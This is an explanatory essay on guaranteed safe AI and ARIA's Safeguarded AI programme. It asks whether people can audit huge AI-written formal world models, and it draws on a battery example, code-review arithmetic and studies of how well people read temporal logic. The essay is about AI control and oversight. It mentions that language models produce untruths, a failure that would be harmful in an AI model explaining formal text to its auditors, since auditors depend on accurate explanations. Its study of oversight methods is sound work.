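# Human auditability of very large machine-built formal world models

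## What is a formal world model, and why would people have to audit it?

A formal world model describes, in a language with exact mathematical meaning, how some part of the world behaves. Engineers write such models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, and scientists do the same for epidemics and particle collisions. In the past few years, some AI researchers have proposed a more demanding use, which is to deploy a powerful AI system only with a proof that, in a model of the world around it, it stays within agreed limits on harm. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, call this family of proposals guaranteed safe AI.

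A handwritten model may be enough for a cockpit, but Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that one would be enough for an AI system that interacts with human users, the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem. In many of the proposals, AI systems therefore write the model and people check it. No such model seems to exist yet at anything near full scale, so whether the checking would work is still unknown.

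### How the parts fit together

Without a world model, a formal requirement can cover only the relation between an AI system's inputs and outputs, as Dalrymple (2024) points out in *Safeguarded AI*. That is enough for some properties, such as steady answers when someone slightly disturbs the input. It is not enough for "nobody gets hurt", because that depends on what the outputs go on to cause in the world.

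Once people have a world model, they can write a specification, which is a formal statement of what must or must not happen in the model. Dalrymple's example is an upper limit on the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been fine if the controller had done nothing. A certificate is evidence that a system meets its specification, written in a form that a small, simple program called a proof checker can accept or reject.

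AI systems and human experts first write the model, and people state the specification in the model's terms. Developers then train a controller, and another AI system searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification. If it finds one, it produces a certificate, which a proof checker accepts or rejects. The searching system can be opaque and untrustworthy, because the checker rejects bad certificates. Dalrymple and colleagues say a checker takes a few hundred lines of human-written code, and conclude that people need to understand only the checker, not the AI system or the proof.

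That greatly reduces the amount people have to audit, but does not eliminate it. Formal-methods researchers use the term "trusted base" for everything that a proof does not check but that must be right for the proof to hold true of the world. It includes the checker, the specification and the whole world model, which is likely to be by far the longest of the three.

### A valid proof about a wrong model

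For example, an AI controller might run a 10 kilowatt-hour (kWh) home battery, buying electricity when it is cheap and selling it when it is expensive. (The numbers are illustrative.) The model has one variable, the charge *s*, and one law: after the controller runs the battery at power *u* for an hour, the new charge is *s* + *u*, where *u* is positive for charging and negative for discharging. Power never exceeds 5 kilowatts (kW) in either direction. In the model, the cells are damaged only if the charge drops below 1 kWh or climbs above 9 kWh. The specification is that this never happens.

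The range from 1 to 9 can serve as the certificate. The proof checker must confirm that the battery starts inside the range, and that from any charge inside it, every power the controller may choose leads to another charge inside it. If the controller has a cut-off that blocks any choice that would take the charge out of the range, both conditions hold and the charge stays in range forever. The checker then accepts the certificate without anyone having to look inside the controller.

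Now put the battery in a closed cupboard. Current heats the cells whichever way it flows. Say that each hour the temperature *T* gains 0.8*u*² degrees and loses half its excess over the surrounding air, which is at 25 °C:

*T*(next hour) = *T* + 0.8*u*² − 0.5(*T* − 25)

On a day when prices fluctuate sharply, the controller repeatedly charges and discharges the battery between 4 and 9 kWh at its full 5 kW. The cells start at 25 °C and reach 45, 55, 60 and 62.5 °C over the next four hours. If they become dangerous above 60 °C, the household has a fire risk even though the proof of safety is valid.

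Running the checker again won't help. Rewording the specification won't help either, because the model has no variable for temperature, and a specification has only the model's variables to work with. What would help is someone who knows batteries reading the model and asking where the heat goes. The missing heat is a model error: a difference between the model and the world large enough to change whether a system is safe. (The model also leaves out the colour of the casing, and nobody should mind.)

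The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes a similar real-world project on using AI to coordinate millions of devices, including home batteries, at the edge of the British power grid. Grid operators have not yet adopted the method because it lacks safety guarantees.

People who do formal verification already know this. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) reminds readers that its guarantees hold in the ideal model and are only as good as that model. The specification can fail in the same way. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) proves that an AI agent's errors never break the system's formal rules, but it explicitly excludes the problem of badly written rules, which the system will enforce while still misbehaving in the world.

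*SWE-Proof* (2026) gives figures for how often machine-written formal specifications miss their target in software repair, where AI systems fixed reported faults and proved their fixes correct. It is hard to check mechanically whether a specification matches what the fault report asked for, because the report is informal, so the researchers had an AI model attack the specifications. When the AI systems doing the repairs had written their own specifications, the attacker rejected between a third and a half of them in one arrangement and close to two thirds in another. The rates are weak evidence about a model of a power grid, since they come from a machine judge and concern specifications for code, but they make it hard to assume that AI systems get the formal statement right by default.

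### What a credal set adds

Suppose someone has caught the omission and added heat to the battery model. The model now needs a cooling rate, the 0.5 in the formula above, which depends on where people install the battery. It might be 0.3 in a tight cupboard and 0.8 in an airy garage, and nobody has data on how many households choose each. For the air temperature, weather records do give the odds. Dalrymple's thesis calls uncertainty with known odds Bayesian and uncertainty without them Knightian, and asks for a modelling language that can represent both.

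A credal set does this. It is a set of probability distributions that a modeller uses together when no single one has a good justification, and a guarantee must hold for all of them. In the battery model each cooling rate gives its own distribution over outcomes, and so its own probability of overheating. Write *K* for the set and ε for the highest acceptable probability of harm. The proof then has to show that

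*P*(harm) ≤ ε for every *P* in *K*

which comes down to checking the worst member. If the controller keeps to 3 kW, the cells settle at most 24 degrees above the air in the tight cupboard (0.8 × 9 ÷ 0.3) and 9 degrees above it in the garage. They pass 60 °C only if the air passes 36 °C in the one place or 51 °C in the other. If the air passes 36 °C on one day in a thousand, then about one in a thousand is the daily guarantee for everybody. Garage owners pay for the ignorance, because their batteries could safely have run at nearly 5 kW.

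Dalrymple and colleagues would treat human behaviour in a similar way. An accurate model of a person would barely be readable and would itself amount to a general AI system. They suggest that the world model instead list a set of possible actions for each person, and that the proof cover all of them. This keeps the model legible but makes the guarantee weaker or more restrictive.

Such methods help with known unknowns but not with facts that nobody has considered, as Kolly and Segerie note in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, a 2023 explanation of Dalrymple's ideas that he proofread (davidad is his pen name). For example, no range of cooling rates can protect a household whose model leaves out heat.

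### The Open Agency Architecture

Dalrymple, writing as davidad, had set out the plan in 2022 in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. He proposed separating three jobs: learning a model of the world and of what people want, planning against that model, and acting in real time. An "open agency" is more like an organisation with many visible parts than a single agent.

AI services that he calls modellers write the formal world model. They build it piece by piece from human ideas and scientific data, in layers from the detailed to the abstract. Human work is reduced to "something more like code review", plus comments in ordinary language. (In code review, which is common in software firms, a colleague reads each change before it goes in.) Some modellers look for courses of events that the current model allows but that a person would find very surprising. In the battery case,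 that might be a cell that charges at full power all day and stays cool. A version-control system, like those programmers use, would record who has reviewed which piece.

The plan rests on several hypotheses, and the one that matters for auditing is the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis. It has these parts:

- It is feasible to train a world model that only describes and predicts, with no preferences in it.
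- The model is "infra-Bayesian", which here mostly means that it works with credal sets.
- It "specifies enough critical dynamics accurately enough to end the acute risk period", the period in which badly made AI could bring about a catastrophe.
- The same model is also "fully understood by a collection of humans", in the sense in which people understand existing science.

Nobody understands all of existing science. Immunologists and grid engineers each understand their own field and trust one another for the rest, so the last clause of the hypothesis doesn't require any one person to understand the whole. But the word "fully" still makes the clause demanding. In the discussion under the post, davidad grants that machines will learn more than people can understand. He proposes discarding whatever people can't understand, so that only knowledge they have understood may have large effects in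 the world. He thinks this is feasible for world models but not for the strategies that AI systems find within them, just as a person can learn the rules of Go without understanding the best play.

Kolly and Segerie write, "Humans would verify the world model line by line." They also relay a concern that an expert in chemistry might struggle to check the model's chemistry because the mathematics of infra-Bayesianism is so difficult. Vanessa Kosoy, one of its inventors, reportedly claimed that only three people in the world fully understood the series of articles that sets it out. Kolly and Segerie also report Dalrymple's estimate that the model would be one of humanity's largest scientific projects but would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. A commenter on *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment* found that very implausible.

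Someone in the 2022 discussion asked whether people could trust AI systems without vetting every change to the world model. Dalrymple said he would prefer such an approach but feared it would not be ready in time. He also claimed that if any of his hypotheses were false, the failure would show before deployment, and the plan would fail without causing a catastrophe. For the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis, that claim depends heavily on the audit, because before deployment a model that people wrongly believe they understand looks the same as one they do understand.

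### Safeguarded AI, from 2024 to 2026

Dalrymple took the idea to ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which backed a programme called Safeguarded AI with £59 million and him as its director. His 2024 thesis for the programme replaced the Open Agency post, which he now labels largely outdated. The thesis centres on a "gatekeeper", an AI-built safeguard that lets an autonomous system act only within the limits the gatekeeper can prove safe.

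Dalrymple's thesis made the demand for human audit firmer. It calls the mathematical models the "root of trust" for certification, meaning that all other trust depends on them, and states that they "must be audited by teams of humans". He concluded that the modelling language has to suit both human readers and formal proof. Experts in each field would supervise AI "copilots" that help write the models.

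Dalrymple also chose early applications in fields, such as balancing an electricity grid, where the informal science is settled and the difficulty lies mainly in the number of components. Auditors would be comparing the model with what they already know. But he warns in a footnote that even a fully transparent model, of crime for example, can contain bias in its parameters and structure that is hard to notice.

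The programme then changed course. In June 2025, ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), still sought an organisation to run the machine-learning area, which was to develop AI for writing models, finding proofs and training controllers. By November the programme's leaders had stopped the selection, according to one of them in an interview (ARIA, 2025), and had begun to widen the tooling work into a general kit for mathematical assurance and auditability.

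Nora Ammann, the new programme director, explained the decision in May 2026 in *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the thesis. Frontier AI had advanced faster than the programme expected, so the £18 million set aside for fine-tuning models would do more good if spent on tools. International agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely.

Human audit is still part of the plan after these changes. Ammann argues that as machines take over the proving, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people need to understand and audit those. She wants a small human team to be able to audit the work of a much larger fleet of AI agents, and the programme is funding tools for this. The phrase about teams of humans auditing the world model is gone, but I would not read much into that, because a world model is largely a set of assumptions about a system's surroundings,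 and those are among the things she wants people to audit.

The first target has changed more. According to the programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA opened a call on 4 September 2026 for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs that rest on clearly stated assumptions about attackers. The surroundings of a piece of software are much easier to write down than those of a power grid.

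Scientific models, including those of climate and epidemics, are planned for later. Ammann expects that verification may have to aim at consistency instead of correctness for these models. The battery model was consistent even though it left out heat, so more would depend on human readers in these fields.

### Where human audit enters the scale

Some versions of guaranteed safe AI don't require people to read the whole model. Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each approach would give if it succeeded. The right-hand column below spells out what people would still have to examine at each level.

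| Level | World model | Left for people to examine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the system's design | No explicit model |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Its predictions only |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models | Whether it gives enough credence to particular human-made models, such as those in the scientific literature |
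| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, possibly machine-made, with a full audit by human domain experts | The entire model |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws | The physical laws, and the data on starting conditions |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | The specification |

Full human audit first appears at Level 3. Dalrymple and colleagues place models that AI systems write as programs at Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending partly on how far people have audited them.

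Level 4 is the most ambitious of the routes that use a model, but people would still have to read the model, because physics alone does not settle whether a molecule is toxic. That depends on facts about human cells, which someone has to supply and someone else has to believe. Level 5 suits a few narrow parts, such as sensors, and Dalrymple and colleagues rule out that degree of rigour for social phenomena. A single system can mix levels, but for most of what an AI system might do among people, the choice is between a full audit and something weaker. The 2024 Safeguarded AI thesis aimed its model-writing work at Levels 2 to 4. That range begins below full audit, which is slightly at odds with the statement that teams of humans must audit the models.

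The top grade on the scale for verifiers, Level 10, requires a proof short enough for people to read and understand. Dalrymple and colleagues say Level 9 is enough for formal proofs, because the small checker verifies the proof so that people don't have to read it. But they offer no equivalent of the small checker for the claim that a model matches the world.

### The objection from 2022, and three replies

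The discussion under the Open Agency post included an objection to relying on formal statements of what people want. People don't have such a statement in their heads, the objection goes, so they would have to judge any proposed one informally. These statements tend to be long, and people judge formal text badly even when it runs to only a few hundred lines. On this view, people could skip the formal text and rely directly on the informal judgement they would use anyway.

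This argument was about the specification, the formal account of what people want, but its point about length also applies to the world model, and more strongly if the model is longer.

Dalrymple first defended having formal text by arguing that informal judgement is buggy and inconsistent, both between people and within one person over time. He wanted to capture only a property that would rule out some of the worst outcomes and secure a minimum of good ones, not everything people value. Laws have done something like this by drawing increasingly formal lines around what counts as definitely bad.

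On the difficulty of reading, he gave three grounds for hope:

- **Compact natural concepts.** The world may divide along lines that people and machines both find natural. If so, the best formal descriptions "could be shockingly compact", and there would be far less to read.
- **Code review.** Google's codebase is not exactly a formal property, he conceded, but it is entirely machine-readable and highly reliable. By his account it has several billion lines, and at least three people have reviewed every one of them.
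- **AI assistants.** AI systems could help people understand the formal text. Dalrymple attached a warning to this one: language models often produce untruths, so reading their explanations cannot take the place of understanding the formal text itself.

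## How large would the model be, and how well can people read one?

Whether any of these hopes is enough depends on how much people would have to read. The model's length can only be guessed, but descriptions suggest it would be vast. Kolly and Segerie liken it to Google Earth combined with two video games, one set in a simulated city and the other about spaceflight. They think it might need a large portion of all human knowledge, with a separate theory for each scale. The model needs enough chemistry to predict an explosion when a robot is running a chemistry experiment, but it can usually work without molecular detail when the robot is only tidying the room. They would leave out physics below quantum chemistry, because an AI system that must prove its plans safe would avoid risky physics experiments. They are unsure how much of the biosphere and human civilisation the model would have to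 include.

### Existing artefacts of similar size

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers and on Android phones, has about 40 million lines of code. Mathlib, a library of mathematics in the proof language Lean, has roughly two million, and a global climate model has roughly one million. These figures are rounded and depend on how one counts comments and blank lines.

None of the three is a close match. Most of the kernel is drivers for particular devices, and any one computer uses only a small part of the code. Most of mathlib is proofs, which Lean checks, so someone who wants to know what the library claims can read only the definitions and theorem statements. The climate model is the closest because it describes part of the world, but much of its code solves equations and moves data around, and it covers only one field. A model that also covered medicine, roads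 and markets would presumably be several times longer. Ten million lines is a convenient working figure rather than a forecast, and a first application such as balancing a power grid might need far fewer.

### World models that AI systems have written

The world models that AI systems have so far written as programs are tiny by comparison. In WorldCoder (2024), a language model writes a Python program that takes the current state of a small world and an action, and returns the next state. When the program predicts wrongly, the language model revises it. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, other agents use the language model itself to simulate the world, whereas WorldCoder's language model builds a simulation that runs without it. People can therefore read the simulation's code.

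For Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player climbs ladders and avoids skulls, WorldCoder wrote fewer than 100 lines. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, reached more than 4,000 lines for the same game by having a language model write hundreds of small programs, each stating one regularity, such as "if the player touches a skull, the player dies". Their system combines these programs into one prediction:

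*P*(next state) ∝ *p*₁(next state)^θ₁ × *p*₂(next state)^θ₂ × …

Each *p* is the probability that one small program assigns to the next state, and each θ is a weight that the system learns from recorded play. The system deletes programs whose weights are too low.

The small programs are easy to read, but readers can't tell what the combined model predicts without also knowing the programs' weights. Suppose one program gives 90% to the player moving left and 10% to the player standing still, while another gives the reverse. With equal weights, the combined model gives each outcome 50%. If the first program has weight 2 and the second weight 1, the scores are 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.081 for moving left and 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.009 for standing still, so the model gives 90% to moving left.

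Even with 4,000 lines, the model predicted the whole next observation correctly only 31% of the time on 1,000 frames of random play, compared with 10% for WorldCoder's program. A planner using the model still succeeded in five of nine attempts. The system also relied on a detector to list the objects on the screen, and the researchers had to patch that detector by hand for each game.

Later systems have moved into new domains. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), programs written by a language model predicted every tested move in tic-tac-toe and Connect Four correctly, and the experiments cost about $2 in total. *Mind-Studio* (2026) covers games in which the player can't see everything. It caps each answer from the program-writing model at 8,192 tokens (word fragments), enough for perhaps several hundred lines of code. *CASSANDRA* (2026) models an environment that involves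 chance and uses profit as the score. *Code World Model* (2026) has a coding agent run an open visual world while a second model draws the pictures. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) explicitly limits its approach to domains whose workings someone can write down in symbols.

The world models are short mainly because the worlds they describe are small. AI systems can write longer programs: in July 2026, they ported Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, getting through 535,496 lines in 11 days.

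### How long one reading would take

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, found that one person can review code effectively at up to 200 lines an hour, or 18 seconds a line. At that speed, 10 million lines would take 50,000 hours, or about 31 person-years at 1,600 working hours a year.

| Artefact | Lines (approximate unless exact) | Hours for one reading | Person-years |
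|---|---|---|---|
| WorldCoder's model of Montezuma's Revenge | under 100 | under half an hour | – |
| PoE-World's model of the same game | over 4,000 | over 20 | 0.01 |
| Port of Bun | 535,496 | 2,677 | 1.7 |
| Global climate model | 1 million | 5,000 | 3 |
| Mathlib | 2 million | 10,000 | 6 |
| Illustrative world model | 10 million | 50,000 | 31 |
| Linux kernel | 40 million | 200,000 | 125 |

Thirty-one person-years of reading is not much for a project that its proposer compares to the Large Hadron Collider. A hundred readers would finish in about four months, and having three people read every line would take less than a hundred person-years. If the model did not change, its length alone would not rule out an audit.

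The model would also keep changing. If 1% of it changed each day, people would have to review 100,000 new or altered lines daily, which would take 500 hours. Over 365 days, that comes to 182,500 hours, the full working time of about 114 people, to read each change only once. Every hundred days, they would read as many lines as the whole model contains.

The Bun port suggests that 1% a day is plausible. It averaged about 48,700 lines a day, so two such jobs at once would nearly reach 100,000. But a port is easier than a world model, because the old program already defines what the new one should do. Extending a world model requires finding out what is true, and writing code faster doesn't speed up experiments and fieldwork.

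The people in charge could also slow the machines down and accept changes only as fast as people can read them. The model would then lag behind the world. If a manufacturer starts selling batteries with a new chemistry and the relevant change waits three months to be read, any proof about those batteries during that time will be based on the old chemistry.

### Do people understand the formal statements they read?

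All these sums assume that readers understand the text. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested that assumption for signal temporal logic, a notation for rules about how quantities change over time. In that notation, "the cells stay below 60 °C for the next 24 hours" becomes

**G**₍₀,₂₄₎ (*T* < 60)

where **G** stands for "globally", meaning at every moment in the interval.

Siu and his co-authors showed 62 people a simple game of capture the flag on a grid and a set of such rules for the blue team. Participants had to decide whether the rules were valid, meaning that every plan that obeyed them would win, whether they allowed blue to lose, or whether no plan could satisfy them. Each person judged 30 cases after a tutorial and practice questions. The rules had only 17 to 49 symbols, and the opponents never moved.

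On average, people got 45% right. Half the sets of rules were valid, so somebody who approved everything would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards approval. They usually recognised valid rules, but they were usually wrong when the rules allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Wrongly approving rules is the worse error in an audit, because the auditor's job is to find the plan that loses.

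Participants saw some rules as formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees. They preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Familiarity with formal methods correlated weakly with the score (a rank correlation of 0.28). The 13 people with that familiarity were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong.

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), also in a paper called *STL*, tried an idea from teaching. They asked some participants to draw example routes that obeyed the rules before answering, and a program checked the routes for some of these people. There were two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. The group without the exercise scored 62%, the group that drew routes 66%, and the group that drew routes with feedback 67%. These differences could easily be due to chance. The exercise roughly doubled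 the time people spent. Without it, they took about two minutes per formula, in which a code reviewer reading 200 lines an hour would cover six or seven lines. A formula had 43 to 97 symbols, so these readers were probably not going much faster than the code reviewers in the calculation above.

When the rules were unsafe, people who wrongly approved them were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed them. They had understood the rules well enough to find several routes that won, but those routes gave them no information about the one that would lose. One participant did better by imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and asking whether the rules would stop it. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing people who look for loopholes for a living, such as lawyers and forensic accountants.

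It would be wrong to read these scores as a forecast for professional auditors. Most participants were members of the public in a single session, working alone and for small rewards. Their task was also harder in one respect than auditing a world model. They had to work out everything that a set of rules permits, which is what the machine-made proof does in guaranteed safe AI. An auditor of the world model has to know what a statement means and whether it is true. (For an auditor of the specification, the capture-the-flag task is a fairer comparison.)

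In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested something closer to the auditor's task by asking students and researchers to translate short formulas in linear temporal logic, a related notation, into English, and English sentences into formulas. They began the work after a research talk in which the speaker made a mistake while introducing the logic, and neither the speaker nor the rest of the audience noticed. Students got 23% or 24% of the translations into English wrong, depending on the year, and a group of 29 researchers who had used the logic before got 15% wrong. When translating English into formulas, students got 47% wrong and researchers 28%.

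A common error was to read "always" into a formula that did not contain it. For the home battery, a modeller might write "if the cells are hot, the power is off at the next step". In this logic, that sentence applies only to the first moment. If the cells are cool at the start and overheat an hour later, the rule does not require the power to be off. The rule needs "always" in front, but people who know its purpose tend to supply the word themselves. The error rates are probably higher than in everyday work, because the researchers picked questions that people had already got wrong. However, the formulas were only one line long, and their readers had studied the notation.

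Small changes of wording may help a little. In the version the students learned, the operator for "at the next step" was called "after", and some students took it in its everyday sense. When Greenman and colleagues renamed it "next_state", the answers seemed to improve. Practice may matter more. Siu and his co-authors cite earlier experiments on Z, another specification language, in which years of experience predicted correct reading better than the type of training. In the same experiments, when a formal statement mentioned things in the real world, readers started reasoning about those things and stopped following the logic, which could be a problem for world models too.

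### What experts can catch

Experts who know both the subject and the notation can find real flaws. In *Paper2Lean* (2026), an AI system translated 20 mathematical papers into Lean and proved the results. Four specialists in mathematical optimisation, all experienced with Lean, compared the formal statements with the papers, with two specialists checking each paper. They found 21 statements, across seven papers, that did not match what the papers claimed. Lean had accepted all 21 because they were provable.

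This is the most encouraging of these results for human audit, but nobody knows how many mismatches the four specialists missed. They also had the original paper to compare with the translation. Much of a world model would have no such document behind it, so the auditor would have to compare the text with the world.

Experts can miss some flaws because the notation looks familiar. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which sorts the errors people make when they write mathematics in Lean, gives the example of subtraction. Lean's natural numbers start at 0 and have no negatives, so 3 − 5 comes out as 0. A model of a power grid might define the reserve as supply minus demand, both in whole megawatts, with a specification that the reserve must never fall below zero. If the modeller used natural numbers, the specification would hold even in a blackout. A grid engineer would read both lines and find nothing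 wrong, because both are written the way an engineer would write them.

Even a widely used collection of short statements can contain errors like these. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found that 16 problems in a test set for theorem provers cannot be solved as written.

More recent work has not settled whether better notation or teaching would help people read formal specifications. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 trained students rated machine-written specifications about as understandable as the reference ones, but the study did not test whether they had understood them. Such ratings are weak evidence, given how confident the mistaken experts were in the capture-the-flag study. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) describes a more useful test, not yet run, that presents the same five properties in two notations and includes one deliberately wrong clause to catch people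 who answer from memory. *Tempus fugit* (2026) is a computer game that teaches people to read temporal logic, but its makers have not yet studied how well players learn.

### Could a battery expert read the modelling language?

The languages in these experiments are simple compared with the one the world model may need. Kolly and Segerie think the model's complexity almost rules out Python, and expect a new language that might draw on category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics. Dalrymple hoped to unite seven kinds of model in such a language, from stochastic differential equations to probabilistic logic programs. The claim that only three people fully understood the articles on infra-Bayesianism makes it sound hopeless to expect a battery engineer to read a model written in one.

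I think that claim proves less than it seems to. People can use a language without knowing its foundations, as engineers do when they work with real numbers without being able to say how mathematicians construct them. davidad also wanted to use little of the theory beyond credal sets. In a footnote to his 2022 post, he notes that other researchers have rediscovered these several times under names such as "imprecise probability" and "robust Bayes", and he sets aside the more ambitious version, infra-Bayesian physicalism. An engineer could easily understand a statement like "the cooling rate is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.8, and the guarantee must hold throughout".

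The trouble starts when several such statements combine. Suppose a household has two batteries wired together, and their cells must stay within 10 degrees of each other. One model gives both batteries a single unknown cooling rate *k*. Another gives them separate rates, *k*₁ and *k*₂. The sets of possibilities are

{(*k*, *k*) : 0.3 ≤ *k* ≤ 0.8}  and  {(*k*₁, *k*₂) : 0.3 ≤ *k*₁ ≤ 0.8, 0.3 ≤ *k*₂ ≤ 0.8}

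If both batteries run at 3 kW in air of the same temperature, they always settle at the same temperature in the first model, and the proof succeeds. The second model also allows one battery to be in the tight cupboard, where it settles 24 degrees above the air, and the other in the garage, where it settles 9 degrees above. That is a 15-degree gap, so the proof fails. If the batteries are in different places, only the second model is right.

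An engineer who saw this difference would know at once which model to reject, but on the page the difference is whether one name appears twice or two names appear once each, possibly in different files. So an expert needs to know what the notation implies about which unknowns vary together, but doesn't need the theory behind credal sets. Kolly and Segerie cite AlgebraicJulia, software that tries to make category theory usable for non-mathematicians, as a sign that designers can hide much of the difficulty. Nobody has yet tested whether experts would then read such models correctly. Siu and his co-authors looked at 25 papers that called temporal logic interpretable and found that none had tested it on people other than their own authors.

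### Would a good model be short?

davidad's hope for compact formal concepts would change the arithmetic completely if it came true. A model a hundred times shorter would have 100,000 lines, and one person could read it in 500 hours, or about four months. A daily change of 1% would take five hours. Dense text is slower to read, but even if each line took ten times as long, a full reading would need only about three person-years.

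Some evidence supports this hope. The battery's heating law fits on one line and covers every battery of that type. AI systems can also deliberately look for short descriptions. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), coding agents played unfamiliar puzzle games, wrote a Python model of each, checked it against their observations, and then rewrote it more simply. Using GPT-5.5, the agents fully solved 15 of the 25 public games.

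In Montezuma's Revenge, WorldCoder's program of fewer than 100 lines wrongly let the player fly around the map and fire bullets, while the 4,000-line model got the ladders and platforms roughly right. A compact model may still exist, even if nobody can find it or read it. The original game came on a cartridge of a few kilobytes, which is a complete description of the game, but in machine code that hardly anyone could audit. Piriyakulkij and colleagues think the difficulty lies in finding a single program that covers everything, which they call intractable even for Atari games.

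Pressure to be brief can also remove the very things that safety depends on. The coding agents' simplification step stands in for a principle called minimum description length, which favours the model *M* with the smallest total

*L*(*M*) + *L*(*D* | *M*)

where *L*(*M*) is the length of the model and *L*(*D* | *M*) is the length of whatever one must add to reproduce the data *D* once one has the model. Suppose that writing down the heating law takes 200 bits, and that it saves 10 bits on each day when the cells overheat. It earns its place only after 20 such days. If a battery overheats one day in a thousand, that takes 20,000 days of records, or about 55 years. With records from a thousand batteries it takes 20 days, so the remedy is data or a modeller who knows physics, but for rare disasters there may be no thousand batteries to learn from.

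Much of the model would also consist of particular facts, which don't compress the way laws do. One equation can describe how every battery cools, but recording which of a million households keep theirs in a cupboard takes a long list. A modeller can replace the list with a range, as in the last section, but this makes the guarantee more restrictive.

Even a very compact model would still be hard to understand. The rules in the capture-the-flag studies were already short, and neither study found that length significantly affected accuracy within the range tested. The formula that people judged least accurately in the second study, with 32% correct, was no longer than others they handled about as well as usual. As far as the researchers could tell, it stood out because it contained a "not", but this explanation is uncertain because other formulas with a "not" gave people no special trouble.

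## What can a machine check, and what is left for people?

People have less to read if the text is shorter or if a machine checks most of it. Mathematicians now accept some proofs that nobody has read in full, because a program has checked every step. People read only the statement of what was proved.

### Why nobody has to read a long proof

A formal proof is a chain of small steps, each following a fixed rule. One rule, for instance, allows the line "B" after the lines "A" and "if A then B". A proof checker needs only the rules and checks one step at a time, so a proof with ten million steps takes longer to check than a proof with ten but is no harder.

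Proof assistants such as Isabelle and HOL Light use large, fallible programs to search for proofs, but only a small kernel can certify a statement as a theorem. *Tactics for mechanized reasoning*, a commentary on computer scientist Robin Milner's 1984 paper, traces several of today's proof assistants to his ideas.

The best-known test of this approach began with a failure of human review. In 1611, Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than about 74% of space, the share filled by a greengrocer's pile of oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that combined a long written argument with extensive computer calculation. A panel of 12 referees found it too complex to check fully. After several years, they reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but too exhausted to continue.

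Hales then set up Flyspeck, a project to write out the entire proof formally, which finished on 10 August 2014. Its main claim is short. For every packing *V* there is a number *c* such that, for every *r* ≥ 1,

|*V* ∩ *B*(*r*)| ≤ π*r*³/√18 + *cr*²

Here *V* is the set of centres of the balls, each of radius 1, and *B*(*r*) is a large ball of radius *r*. The left side counts the centres inside the large ball. The large ball has *r*³ times the volume of a small one, so the first term on the right limits the small balls to π/√18 of its volume, or about 74%. The second term allows for balls near the edge.

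A reader must also check what "packing" means. The definition should say that any two different centres are at least 2 apart. Suppose that someone had left out the word "different". Every centre would then have to be at least 2 away from itself, which is impossible, so the only packing would be one with no balls in it. The theorem would be true, the checker would accept a very short proof of it, and it would say nothing about oranges. (Flyspeck's definition does not have this mistake.)

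Mark Adams, who works on proof checkers, argued in 2016 that formal proofs need to be audited, and used Flyspeck as his main example. He recommended that auditors from outside the project rerun the proof through a second, simpler checker, confirm that nobody has added extra axioms, and then read the final statement and every definition it depends on. They should read these as the trusted checker prints them, because some proof assistants can display one statement so that it looks like another. Flyspeck needed particular care because it used two proof assistants, so an auditor has to confirm that the results assumed in one match those proved in the other.

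In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, most of the human work went into the definitions. In December 2020, the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a formal proof of a theorem he and Dustin Clausen had proved on paper, because he was not entirely sure of the argument and doubted that others had checked the details. A team led by Johan Commelin finished the formal proof in Lean in July 2022. The theorem takes only a few lines to state, but those lines use new concepts that rest on many other definitions. The team therefore proved, as examples, familiar facts about the objects they had defined. If a definition had been wrong, some of these proofs would probably have failed.

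That technique could also work for world models. An auditor who can't judge a definition of "cooling rate" by reading it could ask the machine to prove that a hot battery left alone eventually cools to air temperature.

### What the proof of an operating system leaves out

Software is closer to a world model than pure mathematics is, because it has to work on real machines. One example is seL4, a microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system) that keeps programs from interfering with one another. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C code and about 480,000 lines of Isabelle proof, and that the proving took 11 person-years. The proof has grown over time, and *Comprehensive formal verification of an OS microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes the work of maintaining it as the code changed.

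The specification that people have to read was originally about 5,000 lines long. At the last section's rate of 200 lines an hour, reading it would take 25 hours, compared with 50 for the code and 2,400 for the proof. The proof therefore only halves an auditor's reading, but it gives much more assurance than reading the code would, because it covers everything the kernel could ever do.

Even someone who reads the specification perfectly must still trust other things. The first published account, *seL4*, assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the boot code were correct. Later work shortened this list. seL4's developers now state the result for the binary code that runs on some processors, so nobody has to trust the compiler on those machines. They also warn that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

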